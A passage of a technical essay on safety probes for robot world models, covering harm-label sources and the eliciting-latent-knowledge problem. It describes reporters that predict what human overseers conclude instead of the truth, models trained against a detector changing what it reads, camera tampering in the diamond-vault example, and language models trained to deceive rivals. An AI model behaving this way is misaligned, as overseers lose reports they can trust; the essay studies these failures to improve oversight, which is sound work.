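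Joint training barely helped, which is surprising because predicting touch made stiffness readable in PokeWorld, and a camera-only robot learned to lift the wax by reconstructing infrared images. One difference is how much information each target contains. A safety label is a single yes or no, and with hazards in 17% of the recorded actions, it carries about 0.65 bits on average. The touch target in PokeWorld was seven numbers per step, including the average and peak force, and Tan and colleagues gave steps with contact four times the normal weight. An infrared image has a brightness value for every pixel.

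The label also rarely depended on the block. The frozen design's filter missed 15.3% of the hazards due to the block but only 1.8% of all hazards, which implies that the block caused at most about 12% of all hazards. Its presence therefore decided the label in at most about 2% of recorded actions. In the rest, the encoder could predict the label without information about the block, often from the ball's position and velocity, which it received directly.

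This can't be the full explanation, because the separate encoder learned about the block from the same labels. The other losses in joint training may have competed with the label. Training an encoder to recover the actions forces it to keep whatever the actions can influence, as Toso and colleagues proved for linear systems, but the ball cannot move the block, so this training need not preserve information about the block. The difference in architecture or the braking-time target could also be responsible. Two experiments would help to separate these explanations. One would train the world model's encoder architecture on the safety labels alone, and the other would repeat the joint training with several values of $\lambda$.

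For the arm at the table, a yes-or-no injury label would have the same weakness. If the hand's position makes only a few recorded reaches dangerous, the label gives the encoder little training signal for representing the hand. A target such as the distance to the hand or the contact force would change with the hand's position in many more frames.

### A richer target can also fail

Even a detailed target does not always improve the model's predictions. In *JEPA-x*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a LeWorldModel-style system on simulated tasks in which a robot arm grasps, stacks, pushes, inserts and tosses objects. In one version, they set $\lambda = 1$ and added a head that had to predict 85 numbers from the latent, giving the position and orientation of up to six objects and the gripper.

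Each encoder's drift is the prediction error, over a 20-step rollout, of a new dynamics model trained on the frozen encoder's latents. A drift of 1 means the predictions are no better than assuming that nothing changes, and 0 means they are perfect.

| Training | Object position, $R^2$ | Drift | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.978 | 0.361 | 53.6% |
| Images, with a head for the physical state | 0.991 | 0.373 | 53.7% |
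| JEPA-x | 0.978 | 0.104 | 78.2% |

The head made positions easier to read, but it improved neither the forecasts nor the robot's performance. Training the head to predict the next state, or the change in state, didn't help either (54.4% and 51.3% task success). A probe could already recover position almost perfectly, so there was little room to improve the reading. On four simpler tasks, the state head did reduce drift, from 0.507 to 0.393 in the best case.

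JEPA-x uses the physical state differently. A second encoder turns the simulator's state into a latent of its own, and a shared dynamics model predicts the next latent from either source. Each prediction has to match what both encoders compute for the next moment:

$$\sum_{m,n \in \{o,s\}} \lVert f(Z_t^m, a_t) - z_{t+1}^n \rVert^2$$

Here $o$ stands for images, $s$ for the physical state, and $Z_t^m$ for the recent latents from source $m$. Another term prevents collapse. The physical encoder is needed only during training. This loss constrains how the image latent changes under an action, whereas the state head constrained only what each latent contained. The forecasts were far better than those of the model trained on images alone, although position was no more readable.

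The infrared reconstruction by Kim and colleagues similarly improved forecasts without making overheating easier to read. Delta-JEPA also trains on change, using an extra loss for recovering the robot's actions from the difference between two latents. Zhang and colleagues gave that loss ten times the weight of the prediction loss, and their model completed more tasks than three competing models in all four environments tested. An injury head that reads one latent at a time is closer to the state head in the table. It could make "injured" easy to read from images of an accident without helping the world model predict the accident.

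Wrong labels also do more damage when they help train the world model, because with a frozen model they affect only the probe. When Wen and colleagues paired each video with the physical states from a different recording, task success was 3.6%, compared with 53.6% for the model that received no states. This is an extreme case because every pairing was wrong.

### What the reading is evidence of

If a probe on a frozen latent succeeds and passes the controls for memorisation and shortcuts, then training on prediction alone encoded the quantity in the latent. After joint training, a good score for the same quantity shows mainly that training the head on it worked.

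In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued training LeWorldModel with a head for the physical state, then tested the model with a separate decoder for the same quantities. They call better readings of the encoder's latents "close to guaranteed by construction" and use them only to check that the head had an effect.

They also measured the error in predicted latents, where an improvement would mean more. In a task with two rooms, five more passes through the data reduced this error by 91.8% with the head and by 93.1% without it. The extra training produced the whole gain, which would have looked like a large benefit of the head if they hadn't also trained without it. Neither version improved planning in that task.

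In the maze, the faint trace of the block in the jointly trained latent almost certainly came from the labels, because the model trained without them had almost none. The block really was in the way, so a probe that detected it from this trace would be no worse as an alarm. But it wouldn't show that the world model had learned to represent the block in order to predict the ball's motion.

The distinction matters more when the labels are judgements. If labellers mark someone "unhurt" because the footage hides a blow to the hand, joint training pushes the latents of such scenes toward the direction the head uses for "unhurt". A new probe fitted later to the same labels will find that direction easily, so its agreement with the head is not an independent check. If the world model is trained first and then frozen, a probe can still learn to repeat the labellers' mistake, but only from features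 the model had already formed.

*Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models* (2026) adopts the design rule that no loss computed from labels, instructions or social feedback may change the encoder. Its system sorts observations into a set of learned symbols. When the researchers let gradients from language reach the part of the network that does this sorting, the diversity of symbols in use fell by about 8 percentage points on average, though the drop varied widely across the three runs. Training on labels can therefore remove distinctions that the model had learned without them, as well as add new ones.

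A separate encoder leaves the world model's latent unchanged, but its readings provide no evidence about that latent. The 86% result in the maze shows that the camera images contained the block, but the world model that planned the ball's route had no usable record of it. An overseer who saw only the filter's good results could wrongly conclude that the world model had recorded where the block was.

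A developer who wants the benefits of joint training can still get some evidence of what the world model learns without the labels by training a second copy with the stop-gradient in place, on the same recordings and for the same length of time. If a probe can read an injury from both copies, the model did not need the labels to encode it, but if the probe can read it only from the jointly trained copy, the labels were probably needed. The second training run takes little compute for a model like LeWorldModel but a lot for a large video model.

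None of the three designs penalises the world model for triggering the alarm. Training a model against a detector can make the detector less informative, because the model can reduce the penalty by changing what the detector reads instead of avoiding the harm.

When sensors or a simulator record every collision correctly, the labels that shape the latent state are at least true, and a developer who only needs a reliable alarm has little reason to avoid joint training or a separate encoder. The argument for not training the world model on harm labels is strongest where people have to judge harm from incomplete evidence, because a model that has learned their judgements is a poor check on those judgements.

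## Where the labels for harm come from

A reporter learns from recorded answers, and the mistakes in those answers depend on who or what recorded them. The table compares six sources of answers and gives an example of a harm at the dinner table that each could miss.

| Source | What the label depends on | Main cost | A harm it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | A rule about simulated positions or forces | Building the scene | A crack in the vase that nobody simulated |
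| Sensor threshold | The reading and the chosen cutoff | Fitting and maintaining the sensor | A finger trapped with a force just below the cutoff |
| Outcome recorded afterwards | What somebody checks at the end | Letting failures happen | A bruise that appears the next day |
| Person judging video | What the footage shows | Viewing time | A blow hidden behind the arm |
| Person stopping the robot | A guess about what is about to happen | Constant attention | A blow too sudden to foresee |
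| Vision-language model | The footage, the instructions and the model | About a cent per failed attempt in one study | Hidden blows and many visible ones |

### Simulators and sensors

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can label every frame once someone has written a rule for what counts as failure. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) gets all its failure labels this way. In the simulated task with the green block, Nakamura and colleagues counted a red block as fallen once it leaned to within 1 radian (57°) of the ground. So an upright block counts as fallen after tipping by about 33°, even if it would have righted itself.

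Such labels stay correct when something blocks the camera's view, but they cover only the events the rule defines. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, a collision means that the arm, or an object it is holding, comes too close to a forbidden object. If the arm pushes a box into a wine bottle and the bottle falls, that doesn't count as a collision as long as the arm itself stays clear of the bottle.

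On a real robot, a sensor and a cutoff can supply the labels, as when Kim and colleagues labelled overheated wax from the brightness of an infrared image. The labels are only as good as the link between the sensor reading and the harm. For example, a force sensor in a robot arm's wrist with a cutoff of 50 newtons would record nothing if the arm pressed a person's finger against the table with 40 newtons, but would record a failure if the arm put a heavy pan down hard.

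### Outcomes recorded afterwards

A person can also label each attempt by how it ended. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a latent world model on recorded successes and failures, including matched pairs, because a success and a failure can look very similar. Each label takes little effort, but failures have to happen before anyone can record them.

When each attempt has only one label, whoever trains the probe must decide which moments the label applies to. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares four labeling schemes. Its probe reads the latents of a robot's control policy, but anyone training a reporter on a world model faces the same choice. The table shows how each scheme labels three moments of an attempt that fails after 10 seconds.

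| Scheme | At 2 s | At 9 s | At 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to the failure | Failure | Failure | Left out |
| Only the last 2.4 s before it | Safe | Failure | Left out |
| From 2.4 s before it to the end | Safe | Failure | Failure |
| The whole attempt | Failure | Failure | Failure |

The schemes train a probe to predict different things from the same footage. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts fail at 10 seconds, and the latent at 2 seconds contains no information about which ones will. If the examples aren't reweighted, a probe trained with the first scheme learns to output 40% at 2 seconds, the chance of eventual failure. A probe trained with the second learns to output 0%, because no failure is imminent.

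Podolinsky and colleagues got the best early warnings on their largest simulated benchmark by labelling everything up to the failure. They argue that a probe trained on frames from after a failure learns what a failed attempt looks like, which doesn't help it predict one. On tasks that needed a skill missing from the training data, their probe scored 39.0 for early detection, where 100 is perfect. A competing probe trained on whole attempts scored 30.1, though it also differed in other ways. On a real robot, the two scored almost the same, 25.8 and 25.1.

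### People judging video

Nakamura and colleagues labelled "apparent failures" in their Skittles recordings. Agrawal and colleagues similarly describe failure labels as marking failures visible in an observation. Kim and colleagues counted spilled rice only if it was visible in the colour image. These definitions are easy to apply, but under them, rice hidden behind the bottle counts as safe.

People can also judge video of events that never happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST. A world model learns from recordings, and a search then picks imagined trajectories on which several reward models disagree, ones with very high or very low predicted reward, and ones unlike any labelled so far. The user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral. In a simulated navigation task, with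 a program in place of the user, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Agents trained with competing methods failed 75% of the time.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated this with paid contractors. The agent had to collect apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to produce training data for the world model. They then spent only 10 hours judging clips generated by the world model, drawing a curve to show how good each moment was, with negative values near the edge. Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and most of those falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. Removing the recordings of these falls made no significant difference to the finished agent's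 safety, so people could teach the agent to avoid the edge without an example of a fall.

Having people label clips imagined by the world model is attractive for injuries because nobody has to get hurt, but it assumes that a person can recognise a trajectory that is unsafe or becoming unsafe. The labels describe only the imagined pictures. If the world model wrongly predicts that a robot arm will pass above a person's hand, a careful labeller will correctly mark the clip as safe, even though the real movement may not be. The world model also needs a decoder to produce the pictures.

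### People stopping a robot

Stopping a robot takes less work than labelling every frame. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights of a small drone that was supposed to pass through a gate. The researcher stopped 45 of them because the drone seemed unlikely to make it.

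The alarm system stores a latent for the image at which each flight stopped. A new image's score is its distance to the nearest of these latents minus its distance to the nearest latent from a safe flight. The system sounds the alarm if the score is low enough. To set the threshold, it scores each stopped image against the other stopped images. The developer can therefore use the same few failures as examples and for calibration, without holding any out. With 30 stopped flights and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 28th-lowest of the 30 scores.

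The system is guaranteed to miss, on average, at most 10% of the flights that this person would have stopped. Because the guarantee is about the person's judgement, it doesn't cover flights that hit the gate after the person let them continue. On a real robot, stopping a flight also means that nobody finds out whether the drone would have passed through.

People also disagree about when to stop. In another experiment, a researcher stopped 52 of 100 flights, some because the drone passed too close above a table. Feldman and colleagues describe such choices as subjective. When there are two labellers, they suggest building an alarm from each person's stops and checking how many of the other person's stops it catches. If it catches too few, the developer can keep both alarms and act when either one sounds.

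Kinds of failure missing from the examples cause more trouble. In a simulated room with obstacles on both sides, an alarm built only from collisions on one side missed many more crashes when flights often began on the other. When a quarter of the flights used to build the alarm started there, the miss rate stayed near its 5% target.

### Labels written by vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it can replace the person watching the video. Podolinsky and colleagues used Google's Gemini to label 3,180 recorded attempts. For each failed attempt, Gemini first processed the whole video and output a type of failure and an approximate time, then processed a slowed clip to narrow the time down to one frame. This cost about one cent per failed attempt, and all the labelling cost less than $50.

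The labels used ten categories, such as a failed grasp, the wrong object or no progress, and none of them was damage or injury. A vase knocked over by the arm would count as "object displacement" whether or not it broke. Only failed attempts received a category, so if the arm bruised a person's hand on the way to a successful grasp, the attempt would be recorded only as a success.

Such labels can be wrong. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested eleven models on 250 images of failures and 250 safe images. A failure meant that the robot had disturbed an object it was told to avoid. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly identified 56.4% of the failures and 95.2% of the safe images. Two models never reported a failure. Another caught 85.6% of the failures but also labelled 64.4% of the safe images as failures.

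If 100 out of 1,000 frames showed a failure, the best model's rates would produce about 99 failure labels. That is close to the true total, but about 43 of those labels would be on safe frames, and about 44 real failures would be labeled safe. The researchers decided that the models were not yet reliable enough and trained their filter on simulator distances. Newer models may do better, and a model given a whole video has more information than one given a single moment, but neither can detect a blow that the camera missed.

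### Why injuries are hardest to label

Researchers can't injure people to collect data, as they can break vases. Accidental injuries are rare, and developers often can't tell from a robot's recordings whether one occurred. The same blow may bruise one person and break another's finger, and someone who is in pain may not mention it. Developers therefore have to use substitutes for real injury data.

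Near misses can substitute for actual harm as a source of labels. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language models on 34,912 frames from robots moving around people and obstacles. Each frame was labelled safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, and a frame could be labelled unsafe even if no one was injured. The researchers labelled each dataset separately because the robots had different sensors, including laser scanners and contact or proximity sensors. The model that was best at classifying the situation was not always the best at giving an early warning.

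Closeness can rank movements in the wrong order. If an injury requires the arm to come close to the hand, then

$$P(\text{injury} \mid z) = P(\text{close} \mid z) \times P(\text{injury} \mid \text{close}, z)$$

Suppose a slow reach has a 90% chance of coming close to the hand and, if it does, a 0.1% chance of injuring it. For a fast reach, those chances are 30% and 2%. A reporter trained on closeness rates the slow reach as three times as dangerous, but the fast one is almost seven times as likely to injure someone (0.6% against 0.09%).

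A simulator can record the speed and force of any number of blows to a simulated hand, but someone has to choose how much force counts as an injury. The simulated person also has to flinch or freeze as a real person would.

Accident records could help a developer choose that force because they describe real injuries. To use the records as labels, however, the developer would need the camera images and robot actions from the moments before each accident. The records also leave out unreported accidents and harmless movements, so on their own they can't show how often a given movement causes an injury.

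### What a reporter learns from wrong labels

Let $B$ mean that the vase breaks and $Y = 1$ that its label is "broken". Among all the cases with a latent $z$, let $q = P(Y = 1 \mid z)$ be the share labelled "broken". If the reporter answers $p$ for this latent, its average cross-entropy loss is

$$L(p) = -\,[\,q \ln p + (1 - q)\ln(1 - p)\,]$$

and the slope of that loss is

$$L'(p) = \frac{p - q}{p\,(1 - p)}$$

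The slope is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at $p = q$. This is why, as the first section noted, a reporter tends toward $P(\text{label} \mid \text{latent})$, which is related to the chance that the vase breaks by

$$P(Y = 1 \mid z) = P(B \mid z) - P(B,\, Y = 0 \mid z) + P(\text{not } B,\, Y = 1 \mid z)$$

The last two terms are the breakages labelled "safe" and the intact vases labelled "broken". If the labels are right given the latent, both terms are zero and the reporter gives the chance of a breakage. Otherwise, it gives that chance only if the two kinds of error cancel.

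Errors that occur at the same rate in every situation do little damage. If a labeller presses the wrong button 5% of the time, the reporter learns $0.05 + 0.9\,P(B \mid z)$, which still ranks plans correctly and is easy to convert back to $P(B \mid z)$. Disagreement between labellers makes the reporter's output harder to interpret. If two people label equal shares of the flights, and only one of them counts flying under a table as unsafe, the reporter learns to output 50% for such flights. This reflects the split between the labellers, but could be mistaken for an even chance of a crash. The most serious errors depend on the situation in a way the latent captures.

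### The vase that breaks out of view

Suppose one plan in ten breaks the vase, and a fifth of the breakages happen out of the camera's view. People label the plans from the footage, so they mark the plans with hidden breakages as safe. Suppose also that the latent state distinguishes between an intact vase, a visible breakage and a hidden one.

| What happens | Plans out of 1,000 | Label | Best-fitting answer for "broken" |
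|---|---|---|---|
| The vase stays intact | 900 | Safe | 0% |
| It breaks in view | 80 | Broken | 100% |
| It breaks out of view | 20 | Safe | 0% |

The best-fitting reporter matches every label, so its accuracy and AUROC are perfect on any test set labelled from the same camera. It still classifies 20 of the 100 real breakages as safe, with complete confidence.

Conformal calibration doesn't fix this, because it uses labelled failures and the hidden breakages are not among them. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, the alarm can miss 4 of the 80 visible breakages. Adding the 20 hidden ones brings the total missed to 24% of all breakages.

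A less detailed latent would make a better alarm. If the latent showed that the vase breaks but not whether the break is visible on camera, the reporter would output 80% for every breakage. An alarm set to sound at 50% would then sound for all 100 breakages. With the more detailed latent, the reporter can fit the labels better by reproducing the labellers' mistake exactly.

Now suppose the developer discovers the 20 wrong labels and deletes those plans. The remaining 980 labels are all correct, but they no longer settle what the reporter should say about a hidden breakage. To see why, let the latent contain one number that is 1 if the vase breaks and another that is 1 if the footage shows it broken. Without the hidden cases, the two numbers are always equal. With a bias of $-5$, these three reporters give identical answers on all the training data:

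| Weights on "breaks" and "looks broken" | Intact | Breaks in view | Breaks out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 0 and 10 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 5 and 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 50% |

The reporter with weights 10 and 0 is a direct translator, and the one with weights 0 and 10 acts as a human simulator. Their losses are equal, so the labels are no basis for preferring either one. Adding more examples of visible breakages and intact vases would not change that.

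Reddy and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a runaway train. One person wants to save as many lives as possible, and another objects to diverting the train toward anyone. The two give the same labels whenever one track is empty or the train is already on the track with fewer people. ReQueST is meant to find the rarer situations where they would disagree and ask the user about those.

In the vase example, the case a person needs to label is the one where the vase breaks but the camera doesn't show it. Someone who judges this case from the same footage will label it "safe" again, and training will then favour the reporter that predicts what the camera shows. Training will favour the reporter that tracks the vase itself only if someone checks without the camera, for example by looking at the floor.

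## Why a reporter may learn to predict the human's conclusion

In the vase example, two reporters gave the same answers on every labelled case and opposite answers about a breakage that the camera missed. Christiano and colleagues argue that this can also happen in far more capable systems, even when people label every training case correctly.

### The diamond vault

In their example, a building full of sensors and actuators guards a diamond. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A search then looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some could tamper with the camera, as in the first section's example, or replace the diamond with a fake.

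To predict the footage, the predictor has to compute what will happen in the building. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second head, the reporter, which shares this computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. In their detailed version, the predictor summarises the situation in a latent, much as Dreamer does, and the reporter reads that latent. People can label only cases they understand, so they train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. Christiano and colleagues hope the reporter will then answer correctly about tampering that nobody could spot.

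### Two ways to answer

Christiano and colleagues work out what the reporter might learn by assuming that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor sets the variables for the early footage and the actions, infers probabilities for all the others, and uses them to predict the later footage. If it predicts a picture of a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere among the inferred variables. A person uses a different net to infer from the whole video what probably happened, then answers the question from the relevant variables.

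The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. For example, the predictor might have a variable for each point in space that records what occupies it, while the person has a single variable for where the diamond is. The translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the person's variable to "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".

The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and reruns the person's inference on them. In a blog post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano writes an idealised person's answer to a question $q$ after seeing footage $\omega$ as

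$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big)$$

where $s$ is the course of events as the person pictures it and $O(s)$ is the footage it would produce. In the same notation, the two reporters compute

$$r_{\text{translator}} = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; T(z)\big) \qquad r_{\text{simulator}} = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \hat\omega(z))\big)$$

Here $T(z)$ is the latent translated into human terms, and $\hat\omega(z)$ is the footage the model predicts.

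Suppose the robot arm is about to hit the person's hand behind the vase. The latent represents the blow, and the translator gives it a probability of 97%, but the predicted footage shows nothing wrong. A viewer who knows that 2% of movements hit the hand, and that the camera misses a tenth of those blows, would put the chance of a blow at $0.002 / (0.002 + 0.98)$, or about 0.2%, which is the answer the simulator gives.

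### Why the loss does not separate them

In the easy training cases, the person's conclusion is correct. The simulator reproduces that conclusion and the translator reports what the predictor represents, so if the predictor is also right, both reporters give the same answer and have the same loss. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that labels for probes follow human knowledge and do not reliably reflect what the model knows. Where the labellers are right and the predictor is wrong, the translator repeats the predictor's mistake and has a higher loss than the simulator.

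If human errors follow a pattern, the simulator fits the labels better than the reporter that reads what actually happens. In the previous section's example, 20 of the 1,000 plans caused hidden breakages, and people marked them as safe. On the resulting labels, the reporter that reads "breaks" has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.107, while the simulator, which reads "looks broken", has a loss of 0.007. Random labelling mistakes don't give the simulator this advantage, because neither reporter can predict them.

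With only one such error in 10,000 plans, the gap shrinks to 0.0005, but it still favours the simulator. In *a problem and three ideas*, Christiano concludes that the two losses need to be exactly equal, since otherwise predicting human answers does better. His later work with Cotra and Xu sets a slightly looser requirement. If training favoured the translator when the labels were perfect, it would still favour it when a small enough share of them were wrong. For instance, if 10,000 examples were enough to learn the translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. They treat the tie between the translator and the simulator as the deeper problem because they see several promising ways to reduce errors, and the tie would remain even if there were none.

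### The argument as a theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this reasoning into theorems about an agent that answers questions. They distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A truthful answer $D$ matches the fact $Y$. An honest answer is the agent's own best guess:

$$D = \arg\max_y P_A(Y = y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is what the agent observes and $P_A$ is its own model of the world. A football referee who gives offside because he trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the fact. Developers could then get honesty by rewarding true answers, if they could always tell which answers were true.

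They often can't, so the theorems include an evaluator, human or not, that rewards answers matching its own best guess $E$. An agent that always answers $E$ is an **evaluation simulator**, which generalizes the human simulator to evaluators that need not be human.

The evaluator makes a **learnable mistake** if, somewhere in training, the agent's observations point to one answer as the most likely fact and another as the most likely verdict:

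$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid x) \neq \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid x)$$

In that case, every agent that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator. Suppose that in situations that look alike to the agent, the arm hits the hand 90% of the time, but the footage shows only 30% of those hits. The evaluator concludes "hit" in 27% of these cases, so the agent earns more reward by answering "not hit", even though a hit is far more likely.

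If a blow lands in 90% of cases and the footage shows 80% of those blows, the evaluator would conclude "hit" in 72% of cases. A reporter that answers yes or no would still earn the most reward by giving the honest answer, "hit". But an injury head that outputs probabilities would learn to answer 72% instead of 90%, because cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability matches the frequency of the label.

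The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The goal of giving the true answer and the goal of giving the evaluator's answer then lead to the same best behaviour in training, but to different behaviour wherever the evaluator would be wrong. If the training method does not favour one agent over another that does equally well, it may produce the evaluation simulator, which gives the evaluator's answer.

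The proof is short because it relies mostly on the assumption that the method is indifferent between two agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may output either. The theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome, and it no longer applies once the developers can show that their method avoids the evaluation simulator.

Several other assumptions limit these results:

- The agent and the developers share one set of variables. "The vase breaks" must be a variable in the agent's model, which leaves out the translation problem in the vault example.
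- The agent is never wrong about what it observes, and every question asks for the value of one variable.
- For the theorem on learnable mistakes, the answer must not influence anything that its score depends on, except through the score itself. This holds when a head trains on recordings. It can fail when a safety filter uses the head's answer to stop the arm, because the answer then changes whether the hand gets hit.

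The largest gap concerns methods that look inside the model, because the impossibility theorem applies to training that depends only on the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from interpretability methods to future work. The theorem still covers ordinary probe training, even though a probe takes the model's internal numbers as input. That training scores only the answers, so a translator and a simulator that give the same answers get the same score. To fall outside the theorem, the training would have to depend on how the reporter gets its answer, for example on which parts of the latent it uses.

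### Does training prefer one of them?

Two reporters with equal loss need not be equally likely to emerge, because training favours some solutions over others. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes the hopeful view that there may be a simple way to translate what a model represents into plain answers, and that training might find it first. He reports that many of the machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect some method to work this way. He has doubts because predicting human answers is also a natural thing to learn, especially for a model that already has to predict people, such as the world model at the dinner table, which has to predict how the person opposite will move.

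For a linear head, the preference is for the maximum-margin classifier when a straight boundary can separate the two classes. This classifier's boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) recounts earlier work proving that stochastic gradient descent on logistic loss converges to it.

The result settles the tie in the vase example. Keep the previous section's training data and its two numbers, "breaks" and "looks broken", but let either one take the value 3 instead of 1. Scale the maximum-margin reporter so that it again answers 0.7% for intact vases and 99.3% for visible breakages. Its answer about a hidden breakage depends on how large the two numbers are:

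| Size of "breaks" | Size of "looks broken" | Answer for a hidden breakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 98% |
| 1 | 3 | 2% |

In the last row, the weights are 1 and 3 and the bias is $-5$, so a hidden breakage scores $1 \times 1 + 3 \times 0 - 5 = -4$. Training here gives more weight to whichever feature the latent encodes more strongly. The world model determines which feature that is, and nothing in the head's training makes it the true one.

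Anyone who relies on a preference therefore has to show that it favours the translator. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that a built-in preference protects against bad generalisation only if it suits the problem. In deep networks, the preference is also hard to identify. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that nobody designed the training algorithms to have the preference that breaks ties among perfectly fitting models, so researchers first have to work out what it is. The preference can also change with the training setup. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) finds that plain gradient descent and Adam, a widely used alternative, learn different solutions from the same data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), the feature that a network relies on depends on the amount of training data.

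Even a proven preference for simple solutions might not favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The people in their example see only counts of live cells and think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell. A translator must store the exact cell pattern of each object, while a simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave. As objects get larger, the patterns lengthen in proportion to the number of cells and the rules lengthen more slowly, so the simulator may be simpler for large enough objects.

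*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how differently probes can behave when two signals always match in their training data. Language models learned through rewards to tell an ally a secret bit and a rival the opposite bit. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be detecting either.

In conversations with rivals, one model's probe ranked the true bits almost perfectly backwards (AUROC 0.006), as a probe that read the prescribed answer would. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Two probes on a fourth model were both perfect in conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

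When Jayabahu added rival conversations labelled with the true bit, the probes for the first three models reached 1.000. This addition also roughly doubled the number of examples. The prompt stated the bit openly, so the task was much easier than detecting a hidden injury, and the prescribed answer is not a human's conclusion. But the results show that perfect scores on cases where two readings agree do not indicate which reading a probe will follow when they differ.

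Part of the disagreement is about the standard of proof. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method with one plausible failure. They do not claim that training usually produces the simulator. Someone who has to approve the arm's movements needs to know how likely the simulator is, and neither the equal losses nor an appeal to simplicity is enough to estimate that.

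### A head that answers one question

An injury head gives only one yes-or-no answer, so it seems unlikely to simulate a human. Christiano and colleagues consider such narrow reporters. A reporter that translates the model's latent state needs only a few human concepts to answer one question, while one that fully simulates a human still has to represent how people draw conclusions from footage.

But a narrow head can match the labels without any model of a person. A viewer asked whether the vase broke looks for a broken vase, so a head that detects one in the predicted footage will give the same answers.

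What the head learns depends on how the latent encodes visibility. Suppose the latent has one number for "breaks" and another for "in view", each 0 or 1, and none for "looks broken". The training data contain visible breakages and vases that stay intact both in and out of view, all correctly labeled. The maximum-margin head then puts all its weight on "breaks", because being in view does not determine whether the vase breaks. It will report a hidden breakage correctly. If the data also contain hidden breakages that people marked as safe, the head can fit them with a weight of 10 on each number and a bias of $-15$. It then gives a probability of 99.3% for a visible breakage and 0.7% for a hidden one, so two weights and a bias are enough to predict the viewer's conclusion.

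The head is also less likely to learn to predict the human's conclusion if someone checks for hidden breakages without the camera, as in the previous section, but only if the latent contains information about the breakage. Some joint-embedding models predict only the latent of the next image. If the next image is the same whether a hidden vase is broken or intact, the ideal prediction is the same latent in both cases. Keeping the breakage in the latent is more useful for a model with memory, because the pieces may come into view later.

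A narrow head is more likely to learn to predict the human's conclusion when that conclusion is easy to extract from the latent and the fact is hard to extract. Christiano and colleagues note that translating the latent into an answer can grow more complicated as the predictor grows, even for a single question, while the person's reasoning stays the same. The human's conclusion may also have its own direction in the latent. In language models, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a probe for what people of a past era believed was nearly at right angles to a probe for truth. A world model that has to predict when someone will pull a hand away might likewise represent whether that person sees the arm coming. If people saw every recorded blow coming, an injury head could learn to read whether the person sees the arm coming instead of whether the blow lands.

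## Proposals for favouring a reporter of the model's own beliefs

When a direct translator and a human simulator agree on every labelled case, a developer can look for new cases to label on which they differ, or add a penalty that depends on how the reporter gets its answers. Christiano and colleagues explored both approaches through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible world model for which it would fail. Christiano estimated that there is perhaps a 50% chance that some method can survive every such counterexample.

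### Labels that footage alone would not give

The simplest change is to take labels from the person who planned an action instead of someone who watched it. Suppose a hundred software flaws could let an attacker take over the vault's camera. The planner thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer looks for signs of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds none and concludes that the camera is working. The planner labels the camera as compromised, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong. In the dinner table example, someone could steer the arm into a dummy hand behind the vase and record the blow that the camera missed.

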